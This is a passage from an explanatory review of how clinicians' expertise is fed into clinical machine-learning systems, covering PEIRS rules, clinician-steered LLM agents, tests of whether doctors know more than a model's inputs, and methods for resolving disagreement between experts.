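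Carla takes thyroxine too, so rule 2 suggests that her dose may be too low. But she started the tablets two weeks ago, and TSH takes about six weeks to settle. The pathologist makes rule 3 an exception to rule 2.

| Patient | TSH and T4 | Thyroxine tablets | Rule used | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | High, low | No | 1 | Underactive thyroid |
| Ben | High, low | For two years | 2 | Dose may be too low |
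| Carla | High, low | For two weeks | 3 | Too early to judge the dose |
| Dev | Normal, normal | For two weeks | None | None |

Dev also started thyroxine two weeks ago, but rule 1 does not apply to him, so the program never checks the exceptions to rule 1. The pathologist could write rule 3 without thinking about patients like Dev.

The stored case does not prevent the expert from choosing a bad reason. If the pathologist had chosen Ben's age instead of his tablets, Anna's comment would still not have changed. But other people over 70 with a newly underactive thyroid would have received a comment about the dose of a drug they were not taking. The expert therefore has to know which of the differences listed by the program matters.

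### What PEIRS achieved and what it could not learn

PEIRS acquired more than 950 rules in its first nine months, covering thyroid tests, blood gases and other groups of tests. A staff pathologist maintained it as part of his normal work and needed no programming skills. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinvasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) reports that PEIRS was in routine use for about four years and reached about 2,000 rules. If those four years include the first nine months, the pace fell from over 100 new rules a month to fewer than 30. Errors may have become rarer, or the pathologists may have had less time or patience for correcting them.

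These figures show that a busy specialist can maintain a large set of rules, but they don't measure how often the comments were right or whether they helped patients. The method also depends on pathologists noticing mistakes. Each rule followed a pathologist's feedback, so PEIRS could not improve on a mistake that nobody noticed.

When a report needed more than one comment, the pathologist had to add the same rule more than once. This extra work kept PEIRS from covering some other common tests. The method still spread to other Australian laboratories through a commercial successor called LabWizard.

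A more fundamental limit was the set of features PEIRS could use. Srinvasan and colleagues explain that the experts chose these once, at the start, and could later build new features from them but could not add a new kind of fact. If PEIRS recorded whether a patient took thyroxine but not when the treatment began, it could not distinguish Ben from Carla. The pathologist would know why they needed different comments but would have no way to write rule 3.

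### Why the human must be able to refute the machine

Srinivasan and colleagues use PEIRS, which one of them helped build, to argue for two-way exchange between clinicians and machines. They say that an explanation is intelligible to a clinician if the clinician can refute it by judging it incomplete or incorrect, and that a clinician's knowledge is intelligible to a machine if it improves the machine's performance.

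Passing these tests shows understanding, but failing them does not rule it out. A clinician who accepts an explanation may have understood it, and a machine may gain nothing from a fact already in its data. Srinivasan and colleagues later add that people show they have understood an explanation when it improves their own performance, and that a machine should also be able to refute a human's explanation.

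One medical example is a system that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays and gave its reasons as a list of findings. A senior radiologist reviewed 30 of its answers.

| Radiologist's view of the explanation | Diagnosis correct | Diagnosis wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The radiologist rejected 13 explanations, including four for diagnoses he considered correct. In one case, the system ruled out Covid-19 partly because it found little sign of clouding in the lungs. The radiologist replied that it had missed a cloudy area in the upper right lung. But the developers had trained the model only once, so his reply could not change it. Srinvasan and colleagues therefore argue that a refutation has to lead to a revision. The radiologist should be able to mark the cloudy area as a counterexample, and the system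 should either update its model or show why the objection is wrong.

Srinivasan and colleagues want people to be able to extend the machine's vocabulary as they work. Their evidence that this helps comes from drug design, where researchers gave neural networks the definitions of about 100 chemical structures. With these definitions, one type of network performed better on 71 of 73 datasets and another on 63. A clinical feature is harder to add than a chemical definition, because someone has to record it for every patient. Srinivasan and colleagues also expect that, for some years, clinicians will need to understand machine learning or work with someone who does.

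Refutation is weaker evidence of understanding than the argument implies, since people can also reject an explanation because they misread it. When the same researchers repeated the X-ray exercise with a second radiologist, that radiologist rejected different explanations (the next section covers how to handle conflicts between experts' knowledge). Automation bias can also stop a specialist from refuting a wrong answer, as Srinvasan and colleagues acknowledge.

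### Comparing clinicians' rankings with the data

Ripple-down rules collect knowledge one mistake at a time. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) instead had clinicians judge a model's patterns all at once. The model used 17 inputs, such as age, heart rate and kidney function, to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The data covered 24,508 stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008.

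An algorithm called RuleFit built many small decision trees and turned every path through them into a rule. One rule might cover patients over 75 with very low blood pressure and reduced consciousness. A second step, the lasso, gave most of the roughly 2,000 rules a weight of zero, leaving 126.

Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco then rated how the risk of death for patients who fit each rule compared with that of patients overall, on a five-point scale from "much lower" to "much higher." They did not see the real death rates. Rating the rules took an average of 41 minutes, far less time than reviewing thousands of records.

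The researchers ranked the rules twice, once by the clinicians' average rating and once by the actual death rate. The two rankings mostly agreed. The researchers then investigated the rules with the largest gaps between the rankings, because a large gap could mean that the clinicians were mistaken or that something was wrong with the data.

One rule covered patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. Clinicians ranked it 43 places higher in risk than it ranked in the data. The difference was due to intubated patients, who have a breathing tube in their windpipe. Staff could not assess these patients' responses, and the database gave them the lowest possible score. The model had therefore mixed deeply unconscious patients with patients whom nobody could assess. Among patients with a score below 8, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19%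 of those who were intubated.

A second problem involved a measure of how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood. More than half the patients had no value for it, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, as is standard. Most patients with a missing value had no breathing tube, whereas about 60% of those with a real value did, so the model could use the measure as a proxy for intubation. Clinicians rated good oxygen transfer as reassuring. They were right about patients without a tube, under 5% of whom died when the value was high, but 13% of intubated patients with high values died.

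Clinicians were mistaken about other rules. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise fairly stable, and underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin, which can signal kidney and liver problems.

### Turning disagreement into a penalty

Gennatas and colleagues used the gaps to change the model. In one version of their method, training minimises the prediction error plus this penalty:

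penalty = λ × Σ (rank gap / spread) × |weight|

The rank gap is the number of places between a rule's position in the clinicians' ranking and its position in the ranking derived from the data. The spread is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings, and λ sets how much influence the clinicians have. If two rules each have a gap of 40 places, but the spread is 0.5 for the first and 1.0 for the second, their factors are 80 and 40. Training pushes the first rule's weight towards zero twice as hard because the clinicians agreed more about it.

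The main experiment used a simpler version that removed the rules with the largest gaps. Removing rules made predictions worse on patients from the original data. But removing the most disputed rules improved predictions on a later release of the database, in which its managers had recalculated many values for the same patients, and on new patients from 2008 to 2012. Models with the reduced set of rules reached their best performance with about 400 training cases, compared with about 800 for models with all the rules. When the team kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, performance fell again because the model had become too simple.

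So clinicians' knowledge helped when the data changed, as happens when a hospital installs new software or adopts new treatments. An ordinary test on held-out patients would have hidden this benefit. Gennatas and colleagues point out that if developers choose λ with such a test and have enough data, the best value will be zero, and the clinicians' answers will have no effect. Developers need patients from another period or, better, another hospital to choose λ. All the patients in this study came from one hospital.

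The method also penalises every disagreement between clinicians and rules equally, regardless of which is right. It reduces the influence of the faulty coma-score rule, but also of the urea and bilirubin rules, where the researchers concluded that clinicians had underestimated a real danger. It would be safer to use the rankings to find suspicious rules and then investigate each one before changing its weight, as the team did when it discovered the intubation problem.

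### Steering an AI agent that reads clinical notes

The clinicians in that study could judge only patterns in 17 existing inputs. Doctors' and nurses' notes contain much more, but nobody can list every fact that might be worth extracting. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) introduces HACHI, a method in which an AI agent built on a large language model searches for these facts and a clinical team directs the search.

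The agent first extracts key phrases from each patient's notes and finds the phrases most associated with the outcome. It uses these phrases and its general medical knowledge to propose predictors written as yes/no questions, such as "Does the note mention the patient having a headache?" It answers each question for every patient and fits a logistic regression to the answers. The agent then tries to replace one question at a time, keeping a replacement if it makes the model more accurate on patients held out from fitting.

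At the end of each round, clinicians and data scientists review the questions, their weights and the patients the model got wrong. The data scientists turn the team's objections into new instructions for the agent, or change the data or the code, and start another round. Each review took one to two hours. The finished model is short enough for a clinician to answer its questions at the bedside without a language model.

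In the first test, the model had to predict which children with a head injury had a traumatic brain injury, using only notes from before the CT scan. The children had come to one of two emergency departments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Scanning too few children would miss injuries, and scanning too many would expose children to needless radiation. The team included one paediatric emergency physician and started with 400 children who had a brain injury and 400 who did not.

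| Round | Area under the curve | Problem the team found | Change for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | One question asked about a brain bleed, which doctors usually discover from the scan. Another asked only whether the note mentioned a coma score. | Remove children with earlier scan results, and ask about the patient, not the note |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score increased the predicted risk | Require the direction of each effect to match the language model's medical expectations |
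| 3 | 0.90 | The result was 0.93 at one hospital and 0.71 at the other | Give the two hospitals equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | None that led to another round | None |

The first model had the highest score because it relied partly on diagnoses already in the notes of the many children who had come from another emergency department. Choosing by score alone would have favoured this model, and it took people who knew how patients reach the hospital to see why it was useless. By the fourth round, the result at the weaker hospital had risen to 0.80.

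The final model uses unconsciousness, altered mental state, headache, head trauma and a normal gait. Unconsciousness has a weight of 1.58, which multiplies the odds of a brain injury by *e*^1.58, or about 4.9. A normal gait has a weight of −0.22 and reduces the odds by about a fifth.

The second test was to predict kidney injury after general surgery from the anaesthetist's preoperative notes. It used 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who did not. The first model scored 0.60. The team noticed that the instructions covered patients' characteristics but not the type of operation, which often matters more. Adding surgical factors raised the score to 0.70.

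The team then objected that questions such as whether surgery was "high-risk" were too vague for two clinicians to answer the same way. The third round added examples, such as major abdominal surgery or an expected blood loss of over 500 mL, and the score reached 0.73. On patients from a later period, the scores for the three rounds were 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76. The more precise questions did not improve accuracy for these later patients, although clinicians might still answer them more consistently.

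Both final models did better than established scores that the researchers calculated for the same patients. The PECARN rule for children's head injuries scored 0.75, and an existing kidney-injury score got 0.64 to 0.66. The comparison with expert knowledge is less convincing, because the researchers used lists from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for medical questions, to represent an expert who lists risk factors once and never revises them. A real specialist's list might have been better or worse. For brain injury, the researchers also added factors once considered for PECARN. Models built from these lists scored 0.88 for brain injury and 0.70 for kidney injury.

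It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the clinicians. Feng and colleagues did not report running the agent for the same number of rounds without human feedback, though letting it search longer within a round made no significant difference. Data scientists suggested some of the changes, including the check on the direction of effects. That check compares each weight with the effect the language model predicts, so it could also block a true but surprising finding. The clinicians who steered the agent were members of the research team, and everyone worked at the same institution. No hospital has yet tested the models on new patients as they arrive.

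### Testing whether experts know something the inputs lack

Notes still contain only what someone wrote down. Before spending more effort on capturing expert knowledge, a hospital may want to know whether its clinicians have useful information that a model lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the model's cannot show this, because a doctor may notice something important that is missing from the data and still make worse decisions overall, for example by using the recorded test results inconsistently.

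Alur and colleagues developed a test for this. They find pairs of patients with the same or nearly the same inputs and swap the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the inputs, swapping should be as likely to remove errors as to add them. If the real decisions have fewer errors than almost all the swapped versions, the doctors probably used other information. Formally, the test looks for evidence against this hypothesis:

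*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

This means that the outcome, *Y*, is statistically independent of the doctor's prediction, *Ŷ*, among patients with the same inputs, *X*.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The inputs were the nine used by the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that includes blood pressure, haemoglobin and signs of heart failure. They treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

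By that standard, a simple rule did better than the doctors, who admitted 86% of patients and made the right decision for 55%. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% and would have caught 98% of the patients who had a bad outcome, compared with the doctors' 99%.

Suppose two patients have identical inputs. The doctor admitted the first, who needed an urgent procedure, and sent home the second, who recovered. Swapping the decisions would turn two correct decisions into two errors. A swap makes no difference if both patients had the same decision or the same outcome, so only a few pairs provide evidence.

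| Pairs | Pairs with different inputs | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 1 | .061 |
| 250 | 0 | 12 | 1 | .003 |
| 500 | 0 | 21 | 2 | <.001 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 42 | 2 | <.001 |
| 1,808 | 265 | 66 | 4 | <.001 |

With 100 pairs, only six mattered, and the doctors' decisions were the better arrangement in five of them. If chance decided each pair with even odds, all six would favour the doctors with probability 1/64, and exactly five would with probability 6/64. The test gives half weight to results that tie with the observed one, so the total is (1 + 3) / 64, or about 6%. The researchers' 1,000 random versions gave 6.1%. With 1,000 pairs, the split was 42 to 2, which chance would almost never produce.

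### What a positive result does and does not show

If the test's assumptions hold, no model, however complex, can capture everything useful in the doctors' decisions from those nine inputs alone. That is a reason to look for the missing information, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners, and to be cautious about removing the doctor from the decision.

The score was more accurate on average, so the result does not show that doctors should overrule it whenever they disagree with it. The result also does not show what the doctors knew, or that every doctor knew it. The information they used may even have been in the record, because the Glasgow-Blatchford score sorts laboratory values into bands. Two patients with identical inputs could still have different haemoglobin levels, and a doctor could see the exact numbers. Alur and colleagues report similar results with other definitions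 of the inputs, but the test can only compare doctors with the inputs researchers choose.

A more serious difficulty is that the decision may affect the outcome. Suppose a doctor tossed a coin to decide which of two identical patients to admit. The admitted patient might be more likely to have an urgent procedure because a specialist was close by, and the coin toss would then look like a good prediction. In these hospitals, a specialist usually decided on the procedure instead of the emergency physician, and the researchers counted patients who went home and had to return. Both facts reduce the problem, but Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that change outcomes.

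Even when doctors have extra information, combining it with a model's output may not improve accuracy. In the kidney-transplant project, Roller and colleagues had eight physicians estimate patients' risk of infection. The physicians had an area under the curve of 0.63 alone and 0.62 with the model's help, while the model alone scored 0.72. The model also identified some at-risk patients whom the physicians missed.

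A negative result also does not prove that doctors know nothing extra. The larger samples in the bleeding study gave strong evidence, but a sample of only 100 pairs would not have met the conventional 5% threshold. The test also works poorly with many inputs, because few patients are similar enough to pair.

A hospital with a positive result could examine the pairs in which doctors made different decisions about patients with identical records, and ask the doctors how the patients differed. PEIRS prompted its pathologists with a similar question. The hospital would have to ask soon after each decision, because doctors easily forget facts that were never recorded.

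## When clinicians disagree with one another

A hospital that wants a system to learn from its clinicians has to decide what to do when they disagree. Disagreement affects the reference standard, the answer that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. If one pathologist would call a tissue sample cancer and another would not, the model's measured accuracy depends on which one the developers asked. Disagreement also affects feedback, because one doctor may correct a finding and a colleague may change it back. It affects the system's advice too, because a model trained on one consultant's decisions reproduces that consultant's habits for everyone who uses it.

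Clinicians often disagree with one another. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of tuberculosis in which radiologists disagreed with their colleagues 25% of the time and with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. It also cites a study of 280 referred patients in which the referring and final diagnoses matched exactly in only 12% of cases and differed significantly in 21%.

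### Why clinicians disagree

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, attribute inconsistent labels to too little information, too little expertise, human error and subjective judgment. Within subjective judgment, it helps designers to distinguish differences in clinicians' thresholds from cases that are truly ambiguous.

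| Source | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A tired doctor selects the wrong grade | The doctor gives another answer when shown the same case again |
| Missing information | Only one doctor has seen last year's scan | The doctors agree once both have seen it |
| Different thresholds | One doctor sends patients home earlier than another | One doctor's grades are higher across many patients |
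| Ambiguous case | Half a minute of sleep has features of two stages | Careful experts stay divided after discussing the same evidence |

A remedy for one source of disagreement may do nothing for another. A second look can catch a slip, but it won't change the mind of a doctor who has a lower threshold for treatment. Outside medicine, *Judgment Sieve* (2023) tested different remedies for ambiguity and for disagreement among crowd workers who labelled data. Among the 10% most uncertain cases in two tasks, the matched remedies reduced ambiguity by 21.4% and 25.7%, and disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2%. In a simulation, applying the same remedy to every case reduced one kind of uncertainty but increased the other.

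### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two doctors who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two people, allows for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed proportion of cases on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

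Suppose two consultants judge whether each of 100 patients is ready to leave intensive care:

| | Consultant B: ready | Consultant B: not ready | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant A: ready | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Consultant A: not ready | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 patients, so *p*ₒ = 0.80. By chance, both would answer "ready" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of patients and "not ready" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so *p*ₑ = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

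Kappa depends on how common each answer is. If the consultants had agreed that two patients were ready and 78 were not, and disagreed about the other 20, they would still have agreed on 80% of patients, but kappa would have been only 0.05. A low kappa for a rare condition therefore needs to be read alongside the raw counts. Kappa also does not measure why clinicians disagree.

Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to larger groups. Researchers often describe kappa values with labels, but these differ between scales. Sylolypavan and colleagues use one scale for Cohen's kappa, where 0.3 is "minimal" agreement, and another for Fleiss' kappa, where it is "fair".

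*ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.399 among five emergency specialists reading the same heart tracings, and only 0.086 among five trainees. Developers cannot easily avoid this disagreement by having a language model label the tracings, because a model's labels also vary between runs. Across five runs each on the same tracings, kappa was 0.494 for ChatGPT 5.2 and 0.244 for Gemini 3 Pro.

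### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues studied what happens when models learn from different doctors. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow each graded the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record contained six values from one hour: adrenaline dose, noradrenaline dose, oxygen supplied, blood oxygen level, average blood pressure and heart rate. The researchers trained a separate random forest on each consultant's grades.

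Agreement on the Glasgow data was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383. The researchers then ran the eleven models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.255 across pairs of models and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed less about the patients who left alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those who died (0.267).

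Two of the consultants show how a personal threshold can carry over into a model:

| | Consultant 2 | Consultant 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow records the consultant graded C | 3.3% | 36.7% |
| Glasgow records the consultant graded E | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Bern records the consultant's model graded C | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Bern records the consultant's model graded E | 11.2% | 1.5% |

Random slips are unlikely to explain this difference, because both consultants graded consistently enough for a model to reproduce each one's grades well. Consultant 8 used the middle of the scale far more than the other consultant and rarely gave the worst grade, and the model of Consultant 8's grading did the same. A hospital that bought either model would unknowingly adopt one consultant's standard for "severe".

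The study is stronger evidence that models disagree than that any of them is right or wrong. Sixty records is a very small training set, and few were graded E. The researchers counted A as a prediction that the patient would leave within the hour and E as a prediction of death within the hour, although the consultants had graded only how ill each patient was. Some of the disagreement came from judging a single hour and counting only the extreme grades. In a second test, the researchers used five hours of readings and widened the ranges that counted as predictions of leaving or dying, and Fleiss' kappa rose to 0.579 for patients who died and 0.294 for those who left alive.

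### Majority vote

The simplest way to settle conflicting labels is to take the most common one, which works well when the conflicts come from slips. If three clinicians choose between two answers and each makes an independent slip on 10% of cases, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8%.

A vote can't correct an error that most of the voters share. Raghu and colleagues note that individual doctors tend to grade diabetic eye disease too low, and a majority of them will usually do the same. A vote also hides how close the decision was. The model receives the same label whether the Glasgow consultants split six to five or all agreed, and a clinician's use of a different threshold is treated as a mistake.

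Testing a model against the majority's labels can make it appear better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a test of software that detects abusive online comments. The software had an area under the curve of 0.95 against the majority's labels, but 0.73 when the researchers took account of the people who had disagreed.

### Weighting clinicians by their reliability

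Some clinicians are more accurate than others, so a developer may want to give their answers more weight. The difficulty is that nobody knows the right answers in advance. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a solution in 1979, which estimates the answers and the clinicians' error rates together. For each patient, it calculates the probability of every possible true answer, *k*:

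P(truth = *k*) ∝ *p*ₖ × ∏ⱼ πⱼ(answerⱼ | *k*)

In this rule, *p*ₖ is the proportion of all patients whose true answer is *k*. The term πⱼ(answerⱼ | *k*) is how often, when the true answer is *k*, clinician *j* gives the answer they gave here, and ∏ multiplies these terms across all the clinicians. The symbol ∝ means the results must be divided by their total so that they add up to 1.

Here is an invented example in which 30% of patients have a disease:

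| Clinician | Says "disease" when it is present | Says "disease" when it is absent | Answer for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | Disease |
| B | 60% | 30% | No disease |
| C | 60% | 30% | No disease |

If the patient has the disease, B and C have both missed it, which each does 40% of the time:

- **Disease present:** 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0456
- **Disease absent:** 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0172

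The probability of disease is 0.0456 / (0.0456 + 0.0172), or about 73%. A majority vote would have recorded "no disease".

To find the error rates, the method usually starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and counting each clinician's errors against it. It then applies the rule to every patient and recounts the errors using the new probabilities. This patient now counts as 0.73 of a missed case for B and for C, and as 0.27 of a false alarm for A. The method keeps applying the rule and recounting the errors until the numbers stop changing.

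Dawid and Skene's method suits clinicians who differ in skill, and it can allow for a clinician who is consistently stricter than the others. But it assumes that every patient has one true answer and that clinicians err independently. If B and C trained together and learned the same wrong rule, they will often agree, and the method may rate A as the unreliable one.

In its basic form, the method also assumes that a clinician is equally likely to err on easy and hard patients with the same true answer. Raghu and colleagues show why this is unrealistic with two photographs of the back of the eye. The doctors who first graded them all found no diabetic eye disease in one, but their grades for the other varied widely. A panel later agreed that neither photograph showed the disease.

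Sylolypavan and colleagues tried a cruder form of weighting. They measured how well a model could learn each consultant's grades and kept only the consultants whose models scored above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Bern records, a model trained on this smaller group's majority vote scored 0.438, compared with 0.254 for one trained on the majority vote of all eleven. But a model could easily learn the grades of a consultant who gave every patient a B, and might struggle with those of a consultant who weighed subtle combinations of signs. In the test with five hours of readings and wider ranges, consultants whose grades were easier to learn tended to have models that did worse in Bern (a correlation of −0.51). Excluding a doctor's judgment on this measure alone would be risky.

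### Adjudication by discussion

Adjudication gives clinicians a chance to change their minds, which voting and weighting do not. Experts who disagree on a case review it together and try to reach a common answer. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, studied the process with 36 sleep professionals, mostly registered technologists. The participants classified each 30-second window of a night's recording as wakefulness, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep or one of three other sleep stages.

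The researchers first watched three technologists settle disputes in person and by video call. Jokes about colleagues' grading styles distracted the group, and the people who were most dominant or seemed most expert had more influence. The researchers therefore built a website that hid everyone's identity. The three experts took turns reviewing the disputed windows, so they did not need to find a time when all of them were free.

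They also turned the official scoring guideline into 36 rules. One rule assigns a window to REM sleep if it has rapid eye movements, low muscle tone in the chin and a certain pattern of brain waves. During adjudication, each expert saw the others' choices and reasons, chose a stage, cited at least one rule, and recorded to what degree the evidence for that rule was present. Experts could use a comment box for anything the rules did not cover.

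Twelve groups of three experts each scored one patient's night. Working alone, experts in the same group disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows, or 44%. After each expert had reviewed the disputes once, 1,667 were still unresolved, so full agreement had risen from 56% to 84% of windows.

The experts' records show that disagreement was more likely when group members had different levels of experience or had filtered or scaled the signals differently on their screens. Differences in scaling did not make a dispute harder to resolve, probably because people could adjust the screen and look again. Disputes about what the signal contained were much harder to resolve. When only some of the experts cited slow brain waves in their reasons, the odds that a dispute would remain were about 170 times as high, with the other measured factors held constant. Different levels of experience multiplied those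 odds by only about 1.8.

A developer could use this information to revise the guideline's description of slow waves. A table of final labels would not show the need for that revision. Such discussions are also useful for teaching. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten eye-care professionals who were not specialists received feedback on their mistakes, with or without the expert discussions that had settled the cases. The discussions significantly improved their understanding of the reasons for the correct diagnosis.

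Adjudication suits disagreements caused by slips, missing information or unclear guidelines. It can also change results that affect treatment. In the sleep study, it changed the proportion of the night that experts classified as REM sleep by between −7.5% and +1.4%, and doctors use that figure when they assess sleep apnoea and some brain diseases. The study had no independent check on whether the new figures were more accurate. Experts may give in to a colleague, and a single agreed label does not show when this has happened. Some of the unresolved disputes might have been resolved with more time, since the first reviewer in each group had no chance to answer the others' later arguments.

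The process is also expensive. The researchers paid each expert $112.50, for a total of about $340 per night of sleep. A hospital could afford that for a test set or difficult cases, but probably not for every recording.

### Three clinicians and a video of an infant

Schaekermann and colleagues' website requires experts to put their reasons into words, but they cannot always do so. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement that clinicians settled almost without speaking. For 18 months, the researchers followed a team in Trondheim, Norway, developing a system to predict an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Specialists usually cannot make a confident diagnosis until a child is one or two years old, and one of them described the assessment as a "gut feeling".

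The developers asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians could not say. The team then showed them the system's overall risk score with no explanation. For the second infant, the score was 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video.

The developers did not know how to support clinicians who disagreed until they watched three clinicians disagree about whether a baby showed signs of cerebral palsy. One saw signs and the other two did not. She played the relevant ten seconds of the video several times, pointing at the screen. After the third replay, both colleagues said they saw the signs too, and the three agreed on a follow-up appointment.

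The developers realised that clinicians might want to examine the system's opinion in the same way. They added a graph that shows the predicted risk for each five-second window of the video, so a clinician can find the part that raised the score and watch it again. For the third infant, the system predicted an overall risk of 8%, with a rise near the end. Hanne and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing on its own. (The next section discusses what clinicians do when they disagree with a system.)

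The developers had expected to need a technical explanation of the model, but learned from the dispute that clinicians wanted to examine the same evidence. This approach suits disagreements in which one person has missed something that others can recognise once they see it. But it leaves no record of why people changed their minds. Nobody yet knew whether the infant had cerebral palsy, and the two colleagues may have been swayed partly by the first clinician's confidence. A system could reduce that risk by asking each clinician for a private opinion before the group watches the video. The study followed only nine infants and three clinicians at one hospital, so other teams may settle their disputes differently.

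### Keeping the full spread of opinion

If experts remain divided, developers can keep all their answers instead of choosing one, and train the model to predict the distribution of answers. In sleep medicine, the result is a hypnodensity graph, which gives the probability of each sleep stage for every 30-second window. A window might have a 60% probability of light sleep and a 40% probability of wakefulness.

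*Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* (2023) compared this kind of output with the judgments of 6 to 12 experts on 95 recordings. All the experts agreed on 46% of windows in the dataset with six scorers, 38% in the one with nine and 32% in the one with twelve. A reference standard with one label per window would therefore have hidden disagreement in most windows. In 4TU.Health's *How these sleep scientists are embracing uncertainty* (2025), two researchers in Eindhoven argue for using this kind of output to show patients' sleep because "there is information lurking in uncertainty".

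This approach best suits truly ambiguous cases because it does not force an answer that the evidence cannot support. But it needs many opinions per case, because with three experts the proportion choosing any answer can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The percentages also don't show who disagreed or why. A 60–40 split could mean that the signal is ambiguous, that four experts out of ten missed something, or that two hospitals follow different rules. Developers should store each expert's answer separately so that someone can investigate the disagreement.

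### Choosing whose judgments count

Gordon and colleagues' jury learning lets users decide which people's opinions a model should follow. The model learns to predict how each person who labelled the training data would judge a new case. The user then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries with that makeup, predicts every member's answer, averages the answers within each jury and reports the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the result.

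Gordon and colleagues tested the method on abusive online comments. Eighteen online community moderators chose juries that were more diverse than the people who labeled the original dataset, and their choices changed 14% of the model's classifications. The method's average error in predicting individuals' ratings was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

No comparable test has involved clinicians, but the eleven Glasgow models are something like a jury. A unit with few spare beds could use them to predict how consultants who discharge patients earlier would grade a patient, and compare that with the prediction for more cautious consultants. This approach would suit disagreements caused by different thresholds, especially when doctors weigh a missed case against a false alarm differently. Choosing the jury openly is better than relying by default on the preferences of whoever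 labelled the data.

A jury is a poor way to settle facts. If specialists can recognise a fracture that generalists miss, adding generalists makes the answer worse without making it fairer. A user could also keep changing the jury until it gave the answer they wanted. The jurors' votes are only predictions, which may be unreliable for a doctor who labelled just 60 records. A clinical version would need to show who is on the jury and record every change to it.

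### Showing clinicians where experts would differ

An assistant that gives everyone the same confident answer can hide disagreement. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* found that physicians' decisions about two kinds of cancer became more alike when an AI system helped them. It attributes this to reduced uncertainty, but physicians who all follow the same advice will agree more even if the advice is wrong.

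An ambiguity-aware assistant tells the user that experts would probably differ on a case, and why. For a window of sleep data, it might report that the sleep stage depends on whether the user considers the slow waves large enough. The University of Waterloo's *Ambiguity-aware AI Assistants for Medical Data Analysis* (2020) compares such an assistant with a conventional one. Both gave a label and a numerical estimate of uncertainty. Schaekermann's dissertation, *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, reports evidence that the ambiguity-aware version can help people decide which of its labels to trust and which to check. Gordon and colleagues cite a simulation, possibly the same study, in which arguments for competing answers led users to review more of the contentious cases themselves.

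The researchers simulated the assistant with records of real experts' discussions, so the comparison shows how people respond to good information about disagreement. A working system would have to predict whether and why experts would disagree about a patient no panel has discussed. Poor predictions would send clinicians to check the wrong cases.

### Predicting which patients need a second opinion

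Raghu and colleagues tested whether a model can predict from an image alone when doctors will disagree. They used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade from 1 (no diabetic eye disease) to 5 (the most advanced form). Patients with a grade of 3 or more need to see a specialist promptly. On more than 20% of the images, doctors disagreed about whether the patient had reached grade 3.

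The researchers measured disagreement as the probability that two grades drawn at random from those given to an image would differ:

*U* = 1 − Σ*p*ₗ²

Here *p*ₗ is the proportion of doctors who gave grade *l*. If two doctors choose grade 2 and one chooses grade 3, *U* = 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or about 0.44. If all three agree, *U* = 0.

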